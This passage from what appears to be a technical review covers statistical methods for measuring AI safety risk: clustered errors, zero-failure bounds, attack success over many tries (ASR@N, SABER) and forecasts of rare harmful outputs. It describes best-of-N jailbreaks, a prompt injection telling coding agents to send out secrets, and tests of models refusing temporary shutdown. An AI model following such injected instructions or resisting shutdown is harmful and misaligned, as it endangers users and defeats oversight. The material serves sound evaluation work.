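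Miller introduced the method mainly for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one text. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. This threefold increase comes from the groups of questions, although *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library based on Miller's paper, attributes it to repeated sampling of the same item. When a safety benchmark contains many variations of one request, evaluators should therefore treat each request, with all its variations and samples, as one cluster.

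Bowyer and colleagues found that on small benchmarks, intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely. In their simulations, only a Bayesian interval that modeled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The Bayesian interval had an advantage, because the simulated data came from the model it assumes. There is no consensus on switching to Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) mostly keeps to frequentist methods, although it cites one of the intervals it recommends as evidence for Bayesian methods.

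Messing raises a different objection, that clustering by question leaves out the choice of judge. He had three judges label 141 responses to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' averages made up 43.8% of the variance of the mean score, and disagreements about particular responses another 16.7%. Adding prompts doesn't shrink the part due to the judges' averages, so in his simulations the intervals that ignored judge effects covered the true value less often as the number of items grew. Variation between repeated calls to the judges contributed less than 0.5%, but the responses were fixed, so this doesn't show whether sampling the tested model again is useful.

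### A benchmark with no harmful responses

If 300 prompts get 10 samples each and none of the 3,000 responses is harmful, every standard error above is zero. The zero-failure formula still gives bounds, but they differ enormously depending on the claim:

| Claim | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Mean risk of these 300 prompts | 0.10% |
| Mean risk of the population from which they were drawn at random | 0.99% |
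| Share of the 300 prompts with a harm probability above 1% | 9.7% |
| Harm probability of one prompt chosen in advance | 26% |
| Harm probabilities of all 300 prompts at once | 58% |

The bound of 0.10% comes from putting 3,000 samples into the formula, as if all the prompts had the same harm probability. They don't need to. With p̄ for the mean risk, the proof takes three steps:

1. The responses are independent, so the chance of a clean run is the product of (1 − p_i)^n over all K prompts.
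2. The geometric mean of a set of numbers is never larger than their ordinary average. The average of the values 1 − p_i is 1 − p̄, so their product is at most (1 − p̄)^K, and the chance of a clean run is at most (1 − p̄)^(Kn).
3. If p̄ is above U = 1 − δ^(1/(Kn)), this chance is below δ. The bound is therefore wrong in at most a share δ of experiments.

For a given mean risk, differences between prompts only make a clean run less likely. If one prompt has a harm probability of 30% and the other 299 have zero, the mean risk is 0.1%, but the chance of a clean run is 2.8%, compared with 5.0% if all 300 prompts had a harm probability of 0.1%. If the prompts have different numbers of samples, the same proof bounds the average harm probability weighted by n_i, which isn't the mean risk.

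*Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) includes this inequality and also covers the case where some trials succeed. Applied to harmful responses, its results show that the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound, computed from the pooled count, is still valid for the mean risk unless exactly one response is harmless. The lower bound is slightly too high when exactly one response is harmful. With 3,000 responses, it should be 0.00167% instead of 0.00171%. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) gives explicit formulas for such bounds.

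This is consistent with Miller's warning against pooling, because his standard errors are for the population of prompts that the benchmark was drawn from. For that population, the 300 prompts count as only 300 observations, which gives the bound of 0.99%. If 1% of the population always leads to harm and the rest never does, a random set of 300 prompts will contain none of the harmful ones 4.9% of the time, and sampling each prompt ten times instead of once doesn't change that.

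The bound on the share of dangerous prompts also follows from the product in the proof. If 30 prompts had a harm probability above 1%, their 300 samples would all be clean less than 5% of the time. So, with 95% confidence, at most 29 prompts, or 9.7%, exceed 1%.

### Bounding every prompt at once

A 95% bound on one prompt may be wrong 5% of the time, so among 300 such bounds up to 15 could be wrong on average. To have 95% confidence in all of them together, the evaluator can divide the permitted error rate by the number of prompts. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it works because the chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their separate chances. Each prompt then gets an error rate of 0.05/300, and the bound after 10 clean samples is

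1 − (0.05/300)^(1/10) = 58%

To bring the bound down to 1% for every prompt, each needs

n = ln(0.05/300)/ln(0.99) ≈ 866

clean samples, or about 260,000 responses in total. A single prompt needs 299, so the correction multiplies the cost per prompt by 2.9. It grows slowly with the size of the benchmark. For 3,000 prompts, the figure is 1,095 samples each.

An evaluator can bound the risk of every prompt with fewer samples if the whole benchmark run is clean, meaning that no response is harmful. If the worst prompt has a harm probability above 26%, its 10 samples are all clean less than 5% of the time, so the whole run is clean less than 5% of the time too. A clean run therefore bounds even the worst prompt at 26% with 95% confidence, and a clean run with 299 samples per prompt bounds it at 1%. This holds only if the evaluator decides beforehand to make no claim about individual prompts if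 any response is harmful. With 299 samples for each of 300 prompts, a model with a mean risk of only 0.01% would give about nine harmful responses on average, so it has almost no chance of a clean run.

The Bonferroni bounds hold however many responses are harmful. If one of a prompt's 866 responses is harmful, the bound for that prompt rises to about 1.3%, and the bounds for the other prompts don't change. This usually makes Bonferroni bounds more practical for a large benchmark.

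### Sharing information between prompts

After 10 clean samples, a bound of 26% or 58% on one prompt seems too pessimistic if the other 299 prompts were clean too. Hierarchical models use that information. They treat the p_i as draws from a common distribution and estimate the distribution from all the prompts together. A common choice is

p_i ~ Beta(a, b) and x_i ~ Binomial(n, p_i)

where the data for the whole benchmark determine a and b. (The same model can also extrapolate to larger numbers of attempts.) Given a and b, the estimate for one prompt is

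(a + x_i)/(a + b + n)

This is a weighted average of the prompt's own rate, x_i/n, and the average of the common distribution, a/(a + b). The prompt's own rate has a weight of n/(a + b + n), which grows with n. Statisticians call the pull toward the common average shrinkage.

Kher and colleagues instead give each prompt a separate prior. They chose this for simplicity and mention modelling the dependence between prompts as a possible extension. Separate priors can dominate the result when harm is rare. With a uniform prior for each of the 300 prompts, the clean benchmark gives every prompt an estimate of 1/12. The estimated mean risk is therefore 8.3%, with a 95% credible interval from 7.5% to 9.2%, while the pooled bound on the same data is 0.1%. The estimate is so high because each prior acts like one extra harmful response, which makes 300 across the benchmark. A hierarchical model avoids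 this because the 300 clean prompts move the common distribution towards zero.

Shrinkage can make a bad prompt look safe. Suppose the fitted distribution has a = 0.25 and b = 49.75, which gives an average of 0.5%. One prompt has a true harm probability of 20%, and 2 of its 10 responses are harmful. The shrunken estimate for this prompt is 2.25/60, or 3.75%, with a 95% upper bound of about 8%. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which uses only that prompt's data, is 51%. The shrunken estimate is too low because the fitted distribution puts less than a millionth of its probability above 20%. With 200 harmful responses in 1,000 samples, the estimate would be 19%.

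Shrinkage reduces the average error over all prompts when the prompts resemble each other, but a safety test is meant to find the prompts that are unlike the rest. An evaluator can reduce the risk of underestimating these by adding a separate group for dangerous prompts to the statistical model, or by sharing information only within a category of harm. It also helps to analyze the data both with separate effects and with partly pooled ones, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did for five tasks in a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. If the two estimates for a prompt differ substantially, that prompt needs more samples.

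Pooling is less risky for estimating an overall effect. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used a hierarchical model to combine results from several settings into one estimate of how much stopping an evaluation early changed its scores. The bound from a prompt's own samples is safer for a claim about that particular prompt.

### Broadwater's comparison of shallow and deep tests

Broadwater tested whether taking more samples per prompt changes the comparison between models. He took five prompts from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH, about 90 in total, and ran two tests on four models. The shallow test used three samples per prompt at temperature 0. The deep test used 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged the responses.

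In the shallow test, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B looked almost equally safe, with scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the deep test at temperature 0, Gemma failed in 19.5% of responses, 2.5 times the rate of GPT-OSS (7.8%). Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can miss important differences between models.

His main definition of failure includes gibberish and any response to a harmful request that doesn't explicitly refuse, even if the response is safe. These failure rates are therefore much higher than the mean risk in the sense used here.

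The number of samples also can't explain the change in the comparison. An average over prompts has the same expected value with 3 samples as with 100. Broadwater's shallow score gives 1 point for a safe response, half a point for a non-refusal and none for harm or gibberish. Applying these points to the labels from the deep test gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Sampling the same prompts three times each at the same temperature should have produced similar scores, so something other than the number of samples probably differed between the tests.

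Broadwater also found that the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the deep test for every model. This is good evidence that the shallow test missed failures on individual prompts, but it doesn't show that its estimate of the average was wrong.

Using more prompts, with fewer responses to each, would have been better for comparing averages. If responses to the same prompt at temperature 0 are nearly always alike, 9,000 responses to 90 prompts carry little more information than one response to each prompt. The standard error of Gemma's 19.5%, as an estimate for the population of similar prompts, could then be as high as 4.2 points. Each risk category has only five prompts, so its results are weak evidence about other prompts in that category.

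Broadwater, an independent researcher and the study's only author, reports a manual check of 100 of the 72,620 labels. The gap between the shallow and deep scores is a good reason for another team to repeat the comparison, using the same judge and scoring rule in both tests.

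## Risk when a prompt is tried many times

Someone who gets a refusal can simply ask again. The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the expected share of a benchmark's prompts that yield at least one harmful response in N attempts. If attempts are independent, it is the average of the exposure formula over the K prompts:

ASR@N = (1/K) × the sum over prompts of [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

ASR@1 is the mean risk. For larger N, ASR@N can differ greatly between two models with the same mean risk. The hypothetical Models A and B both have a mean risk of 1%, but ASR@100 is 1% for A (always harmful on one prompt in 100) and 63% for B (harmful 1% of the time on every prompt). These are the lowest and highest possible values for that mean risk. Repeating a prompt that has already produced a harmful answer doesn't raise ASR@N, so ASR@N is highest when the risk is spread evenly across prompts and lowest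 when it is all concentrated in a few.

Research on code and mathematics uses the same formula, called pass@k, for the share of problems that a model solves within k tries. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the formula assumes independent attempts. It therefore doesn't cover attackers who adjust the request after each refusal.

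### An unbiased estimate for up to n attempts

Suppose x of n responses to a prompt are harmful. There are C(n, N) ways to pick N of the n responses, and C(n − x, N) of these contain no harmful response. The estimate of the chance of harm in N attempts is the share of picks with at least one:

1 − C(n − x, N)/C(n, N)

Any N of the responses are N independent attempts, so the average over all possible sets of N is unbiased. Kazdan and colleagues credit the formula to Chen and colleagues, who published it in 2021 for models that write code.

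For example, if 2 of 10 responses are harmful and N is 5, then C(8, 5) = 56 and C(10, 5) = 252. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Averaging such estimates over the prompts gives an unbiased estimate of ASR@5. The formula only works when N is at most n.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, applied it to coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs. Their benchmark has 212 tasks with a built-in risk, such as a tool description that tells the agent to send secret settings to a server. A program checks whether the harm happened. They tested 11 models in up to five harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools) and ran every task four times for each of the 51 combinations of model and harness. A task counted only if the agent completed a harmless version of it all four times, so agents that couldn't do a task weren't counted as safe on it.

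Here is the calculation for Qwen3.8-Max, which had 1,010 eligible pairs of task and harness:

| Harmful runs out of 4 | Pairs | Estimate for N = 1 | Estimate for N = 2 | Estimate for N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 758 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 66 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 49 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 |
| 3 | 43 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 94 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over pairs | 1,010 | 16.6% | 20.9% | 25.0% |

Across all models, the attack success rate rose from 46.0% with one run to 51.0% with two, 53.4% with three and 55.0% with four. If every pair had a 46% probability of harm on each run, the four-run rate would be 91%. The actual rate is much lower because 82% of the pairs were harmful in all four runs or in none.

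Extra attempts matter more for models whose results vary between runs. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than Qwen3.7-Max with one run (59.9% against 59.0%) but better with two (64.1% against 67.1%). About 30% of Qwen3.7-Max's pairs had one to three harmful runs, compared with 15% of GPT-5.5's. The comparison is rough because the two models were eligible for different sets of tasks.

The benchmark's headline figures are based on four attempts per task. Claude Opus 4.8's 20.9% in Claude Code, for example, is the share of tasks with harm in at least one of four runs, so it isn't comparable with single-run rates from other tests. Four runs also give little information about the risk after a hundred. Under the 95% zero-failure bound, a pair with four clean runs could still have a harm probability of up to 53% per run.

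### Why the observed rate is a poor substitute for p

For N larger than n, the obvious approach is to put the observed rate in place of p:

1 − (1 − x/n)^N

Substituting the observed rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of at least one harmful response in N tries, gives an estimate that is too low on average. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so an observed rate that is too low by some amount lowers the estimate more than one that is too high by the same amount raises it. With 2 harmful responses in 10 and N = 5, substitution gives 67%, while the unbiased formula gives 78%.

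The bias is far worse for prompts with no observed harm, because substitution gives them a risk of zero for any number of attempts. For a prompt with p = 0.001, the true chance of harm in N = 1,000 attempts is 63%. But 90% of tests with 100 samples will find no harmful response and give an estimate of zero, while the rest will give an estimate of almost 100%. The average estimate is about 9.5%.

When N is ten times n, a single harmful response pushes a prompt's estimate above 99.9%. The substitution estimate of ASR@N is then almost equal to the share of prompts that produced any harmful response in the n samples. In effect, it predicts that no more prompts will fail after the first n attempts.

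### SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that uses the prompts with some observed harm to estimate how risky the clean ones are. It assumes that the p_i come from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, as in the hierarchical model for benchmarks. The chance of x harmful responses in n samples of a random prompt is then

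P(x) = C(n, x) × Be(a + x, b + n − x)/Be(a, b)

This is the beta-binomial distribution, where Be(u, v) = Γ(u)Γ(v)/Γ(u + v) is the beta function and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. SABER fits a and b by maximizing the product of P(x_i) over the prompts, which gives the values that make the observed counts most likely. In this calculation, a clean prompt is evidence that p is small rather than zero.

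Setting x = 0 and n = N gives the share of prompts that resist N attempts:

1 − ASR@N = Be(a, b + N)/Be(a, b) ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

The approximation, which holds for large N, is a power law. Ten times as many attempts multiply the resisting share by 10^(−a). If a and b are both 1, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the exact share is 1/(N + 1), so 10% of prompts resist 9 attempts and 1% resist 99. If a is 0.16, many prompts have a p close to zero, and a tenfold increase in attempts still leaves 69% of the resisting prompts unbroken. (A remark in the paper that risk grows faster when a is small contradicts this formula.)

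The version that did best in most of the tests, the anchored estimator, starts from the measured ASR@n and uses the power law only beyond that point:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a

The parameter b drops out, and any misfit below n attempts matters less.

Estimating a requires sampling prompts more than once, because with n = 1 the likelihood depends only on the mean of the distribution, a/(a + b), which doesn't determine a. For mean risk, by contrast, the best plan was one sample for each of as many prompts as possible. In a simulation with 10,000 responses in total, Feng, Liu and colleagues got the most precise estimate of a with about 10 samples for each of 1,000 prompts.

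### How well SABER predicted 1,000 attempts

The main test ran three automated attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. One attack alters the text at random, one adds text written by a specially trained model, and one has a reasoning model rewrite the request. A classifier from the HarmBench team and GPT-4.1-mini itself labeled the responses. The attacks produce a new version of the request for each attempt, so p_i here is the chance of harm averaged over versions, not the chance for one fixed wording.

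For each of the 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, the team made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000. They then predicted it from 100 of those attempts. These are five of the results:

| Attack | Target | Judge | True ASR@1000 | Substitution | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | GPT-4.1-mini | Classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random changes | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
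| Random changes | Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Random changes | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Rewriting | Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

The mean error over all 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for substitution. In the top row, substitution gives roughly the measured ASR@100, so about 36.6% of requests had still not succeeded after 100 attempts. The reported a for this combination is 0.16, so SABER's prediction is 1 − 0.366 × 0.1^0.16, or 74.7%.

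This is good evidence that SABER can extrapolate tenfold when a model is under effective attack. But substitution is a weak baseline because it predicts no change. The true values were also all between 72% and 100%, so the test provides little evidence about a model that resists most requests even after 1,000 attempts. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, an error that makes a model look safer than it is. Feng, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave the correction to future work.

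The "true" values also depend on the judge. For random changes against Llama-3.1-8B, the two judges' values differ by almost ten points. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses as harmful, even a model that never gives a harmful response will have a measured ASR@1000 of 63%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues also turn the formula around to predict how many attempts it takes for a chosen share T of the prompts to fail:

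N = n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − T)]^(1/a)

With 200 samples per prompt and T = 95%, the predicted numbers of attempts for three combinations were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. In these cases a was between 0.64 and 0.81. When a is small, the exponent 1/a makes the prediction very unstable. For the top row of the table, starting from the true ASR@1000, the formula gives between 17 and 31 million attempts, depending only on the unrounded value behind the reported 0.16.

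### Evidence from mathematics, code and an earlier jailbreak test

Kazdan and colleagues had already used the beta-binomial model in 2025, but they collected samples differently. Each new attempt goes to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. A "success" is a harmful response in a jailbreak test or a correct answer in mathematics. This method suits ASR@N at large N, which depends almost entirely on the prompts that rarely succeed. It works less well if some prompts can never succeed, because all the remaining attempts end up going to them. The two-round plan does the opposite, since it stops sampling prompts once they look clean.

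They predicted pass rates for up to 1,000 attempts on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, and checked the predictions against 10,000 real attempts per problem. The predictions were more accurate than those of two older methods.

The more common older method plots the logarithm of −log(ASR@N) against the logarithm of N, for N up to n, and extends a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues note that the plotted points come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and that some are much noisier than others. The slope at small N can also differ from the slope at large N, and the line often predicted success rates above 100%. The other method sorts the observed rates into bins and fits a beta distribution to them. Its predictions for many attempts were consistently too low.

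The effect of choosing which prompt to sample is less clear. Kazdan and colleagues had difficulty isolating this effect in the real data and showed it mainly in simulations, where the gain was large when a few hard problems were mixed with many easy ones.

They also proved that, as the samples per prompt increase, the prediction converges to the ASR@N of the best-fitting beta distribution, which may differ from the true ASR@N. More samples reduce the noise, but they can't correct the error from assuming a beta distribution when the true distribution has a different shape.

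### What the beta distribution assumes about the safest prompts

Without an assumption about how risk is distributed across prompts, ASR@n only loosely constrains ASR@N for larger N. ASR@N must lie between ASR@n and 1 − (1 − ASR@n)^(N/n), its value if all prompts were equally risky. If ASR@100 is 63.4%, ASR@1000 could be anywhere between 63.4% and 99.996%. SABER arrives at 74.3%, one point in that range, by assuming a beta distribution.

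A beta distribution gives no probability to p = 0, so it implies that every prompt eventually fails and ASR@N approaches 100%. That may be false if, say, a filter always blocks a certain request. Olmo-3-7B gave harmful responses to only 17.9% of Angell and colleagues' prompts in 10,000 samples, and a beta fit implies that the other 82% would all eventually fail too. Feng, Liu and colleagues describe an extension with a separate share of prompts that never fail, which makes ASR@N level off below 100%. That share is hard to estimate because a prompt with p = 0 and one with p = 0.0001 will both usually produce only harmless responses in 100 samples.

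Suppose half the prompts in a benchmark are clean after 100 samples each and the other half have already failed. Here is ASR@N under two possibilities for the clean half, next to the anchored estimate with a = 0.16:

| Attempts N | Clean half has p = 0 | Clean half has p = 0.0001 | Anchored estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 82% | 76% |
| 100,000 | 50% | over 99.9% | 83% |

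If p were 0.0001 for each of the 50 prompts in the clean half, all 5,000 of their responses would still be harmless 61% of the time. We therefore can't use the data to distinguish these two possibilities, and the anchored estimate can be too high or too low.

Feng, Liu and colleagues checked how well the beta distribution fits. Nine of their 12 combinations passed, one was borderline and two failed. The failures tended to have too many prompts for a beta distribution that nearly always or almost never produced harmful answers. Yet the two failing combinations had prediction errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 points, while the borderline one had the largest error, 6.1 points. A good fit to the counts is weak evidence about prompts whose p is too small to affect those counts.

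### When the risk follows a power law

If a prompt has probability p of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, the chance that the model resists N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why the average of this chance over a benchmark often falls only as a power law. After N attempts, most prompts with p well above 1/N have produced a harmful answer, so those still resisting are mainly prompts with p below about 1/N. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(a−1), the share of such prompts is proportional to N^(−a), which is a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this condition on the density, which every beta distribution meets, is sufficient for a power law and, under mild further assumptions, necessary.

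The theory was compared with earlier jailbreak data on 159 HarmBench prompts. For models from the Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini families, per-prompt success probabilities had roughly the required distribution near zero, and overall success rates followed a power law. Llama 3 8B's success rate rose faster than a power law because every prompt had drawn a harmful answer within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very safe prompts to slow the rise.

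Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a summary of their work at Harvard's Kempner Institute, cover both patterns with one formula for large N:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The exponent ν plays the part of a. The rate μ is −ln(1 − p_min), where p_min is the lowest harm probability in the population of prompts. What happens at large N depends on the prompts nearest to zero:

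| Safest prompts | Share of prompts still resisting |
|---|---|
| Some have p = 0 | Levels off at the share with p = 0 |
| None at zero, but some arbitrarily close | Falls as a power law |
| None below some p_min above zero | Falls exponentially in the end |

In experiments with Llama and OLMo models, Halder and colleagues generally found the power law when they sent harmful requests without an attack. Adding attack text could raise the risk of even the safest prompts, which added the exponential term. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B clearly departed from the power law, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to it.

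The exponential term is easy to miss in a small sample. If p_min is 0.1%, the term reduces the resisting share by only 10% after 100 attempts, but by a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000. Suppose half the prompts resist 100 attempts and ν is 0.5. Extending the power law gives an ASR@10,000 of 95%, so a developer relying on it would expect one prompt in 20 to still resist, but the true value is above 99.99%.

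A real benchmark also has a finite number of prompts, so if none has p = 0, there is a smallest value, p_min. Once N is well above 1/p_min, the resisting share falls exponentially, however it fell before. A power law can therefore describe a fixed benchmark only over a limited range of N.

There is also little reason to expect a power law on every new benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that it appears partly because designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty and partly because researchers pay more attention to neat patterns. Their own forecasting method fits a distribution to the per-prompt rates. On synthetic data with a known power law, it estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the straight-line method. On real data, they showed only that the two methods roughly agree when both have plenty of samples.

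### Sampling the clean prompts again

An evaluator can rely less on the assumption by drawing new samples for the clean prompts. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts were clean after 100 samples each, and the evaluator draws 600 more for each of these 50. If all 30,000 new responses are harmless, the pooled zero-failure bound puts the mean risk of the 50 prompts at 0.01% or less, with 95% confidence. For a given mean risk, ASR@N is highest when all prompts are equally risky, so at most 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5%, of the 50 should fail within 1,000 attempts. Even if the other 50 prompts all fail, ASR@1000 for the whole benchmark is at most 55%.

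This bound doesn't rely on a beta distribution and is well below the 65% from the anchored estimate with a = 0.16. The first 100 samples can't count towards it, because the evaluator used them to select the prompts. If one of the new responses is harmful, the bound for the 50 prompts rises from 9.5% to about 15%.

The number of clean responses needed grows with N, the number of times each prompt is tried. At 100,000 attempts per prompt, the same 30,000 clean responses are consistent with nearly all of the 50 prompts failing at least once. Lowering the upper limit on that share to 10% would take about 2.8 million clean responses, or 57,000 per prompt.

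## From tested prompts to claims about deployment

An evaluator who draws a million responses to each of 300 prompts will know a great deal about those prompts, but the results don't automatically apply to others, because even a mild rewording can change the harm probability p by several orders of magnitude. A claim about deployment also needs a distribution of prompts that resembles what people will send.

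Feng and colleagues developed SABER to predict risk over many attempts. They warn that its fitted parameters are properties of the chosen prompts under one attack, model and judge, and that every extrapolation may change if the prompts do.

### Expected harm under real traffic

If a system receives N prompts from some distribution, the expected number of harmful responses is N times the average of p under that distribution. When prompts fall into types, the average is a weighted sum:

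expected harmful responses = N × the sum over types t of (share of traffic of type t) × (mean risk of type t)

Here is an invented example for a system with 10 million prompts a day:

| Type of prompt | Prompts per day | Mean risk | Expected harmful responses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 9,990,000 | 0.0000001 | 1 |
| Plain harmful requests | 9,000 | 0.001 | 9 |
| Jailbreaks | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |
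| All | 10,000,000 | 0.000006 | 60 |

Suppose the developer has a benchmark that is half plain harmful requests and half jailbreaks, with a mean risk of 2.55%. Multiplying that by all 10 million prompts gives 255,000 harmful responses a day, more than 4,000 times too many. Multiplying it by only the 10,000 harmful prompts gives 255, which is still over four times too many, because jailbreaks make up half of the benchmark but only a tenth of the harmful prompts in use. Reweighting the benchmark to match use, with a weight of 0.9 on plain requests and 0.1 on jailbreaks, gives a mean risk of 0.59% per harmful prompt, or 59 harmful responses a day.

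The prompt weights can change faster than the model does. If a working jailbreak spreads online and jailbreak attempts rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a day, the expected number of harmful answers rises from 60 to 510 a day, although no prompt's p has changed.

Most of the uncertainty can come from the safest type of question. If the developer samples one response to each of 10,000 random ordinary questions and none is harmful, the 95% upper bound on their mean risk is 0.03%. At 9.99 million questions a day, that bound allows nearly 3,000 harmful responses a day. To lower the bound to 10 a day, the developer would need to sample about 3 million responses and find none of them harmful.

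Reweighting also assumes that the tested prompts of each type resemble those that users send. The rate of harmful answers to last year's jailbreaks may be a poor guide to the rate for this year's, and changing the weights doesn't fix that. Past traffic or a small beta test can supply more realistic prompts, but users' behavior changes, and attackers adapt their prompts to the model they are attacking.

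### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Even a perfectly representative test set is much smaller than the traffic it represents, so it will probably miss the most dangerous prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous those prompts will be. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p of a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. They then forecast the highest values of p among up to a thousand times as many new prompts from the same distribution.

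The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main results is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel family, applies after a transformation of p:

1. Estimate p for each of the m prompts.
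2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Pair each with the share of test prompts that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the top prompt and 10/m for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b. For a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls linearly at high scores.
5. Set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert back to p.

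The result is the harm probability that one prompt in n should exceed. As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten:

| Number of prompts n | p exceeded by one prompt in n |
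|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.065 |

The same line gives two other estimates. Reading the table backwards gives the share of prompts above a threshold, such as the roughly one in 100,000 with a p above 1.7%. Drawing values of p at random from the measured and forecast distribution gives the chance of at least one harmful response when users send each of n prompts once. In the example, that chance is about 12% for 100,000 prompts, much higher than the typical p of the worst prompt among them. Jones and colleagues also found a high total risk in their data, although no single prompt was very dangerous.

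The straight line is the method's weak point. Jones and colleagues justify it partly by analogy with training, where a model's error falls in a regular way as developers add computing power. This analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't show that the line continues beyond the data. A straight line also implies that p for the worst prompt approaches 1 as n grows. If a filter keeps p below some smaller value for every prompt, the forecast will eventually be too high. Because the fit uses only ten prompts, another random test set could also give a noticeably different line.

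### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered requests for dangerous information about 10 chemical and 9 biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions (the models before training as assistants). They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

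| Forecast | Average error, top-ten line | Average error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among n prompts | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Larger test sets reduced the error, which averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude for the highest p with 1,000 prompts. The normal distribution did worse because its fit depends mostly on typical prompts, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

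Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were off by at most one order of magnitude. Across all the settings, the figure was 72%. For forecasts from 1,000 prompts to 90,000, the average error was 1.2 orders of magnitude. If 86% of those forecasts were also off by at most one order, the other 14% must have been off by an average of at least about 2.5 orders, or a factor of about 300.

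For safety, overestimating p is better than underestimating it. Jones and colleagues' forecast of the highest p was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. A perfect fit would be too low about 63% of the time, because the forecast is the value that one prompt in n exceeds, and at least one of n prompts exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. The method therefore overestimates p somewhat more than Jones and colleagues' comparison suggests, because they say an unbiased method would be too low half the time.

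A second experiment used two-option questions, such as whether the model would accept a temporary shutdown. The prompts were about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields like sales and medicine, and p was the probability of choosing the misaligned option. Forecasts of the highest p were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on a normal distribution. When no system prompt in the test set raised p above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18. A model's answers to such questions are also weak evidence of what it does when it can act.

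The method seems best suited to planning automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another. The future prompts then come from the same generator as the test prompts, so the main assumption holds. Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose between many prompts from a cheap attacker and fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

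### A fixed sentence in place of p

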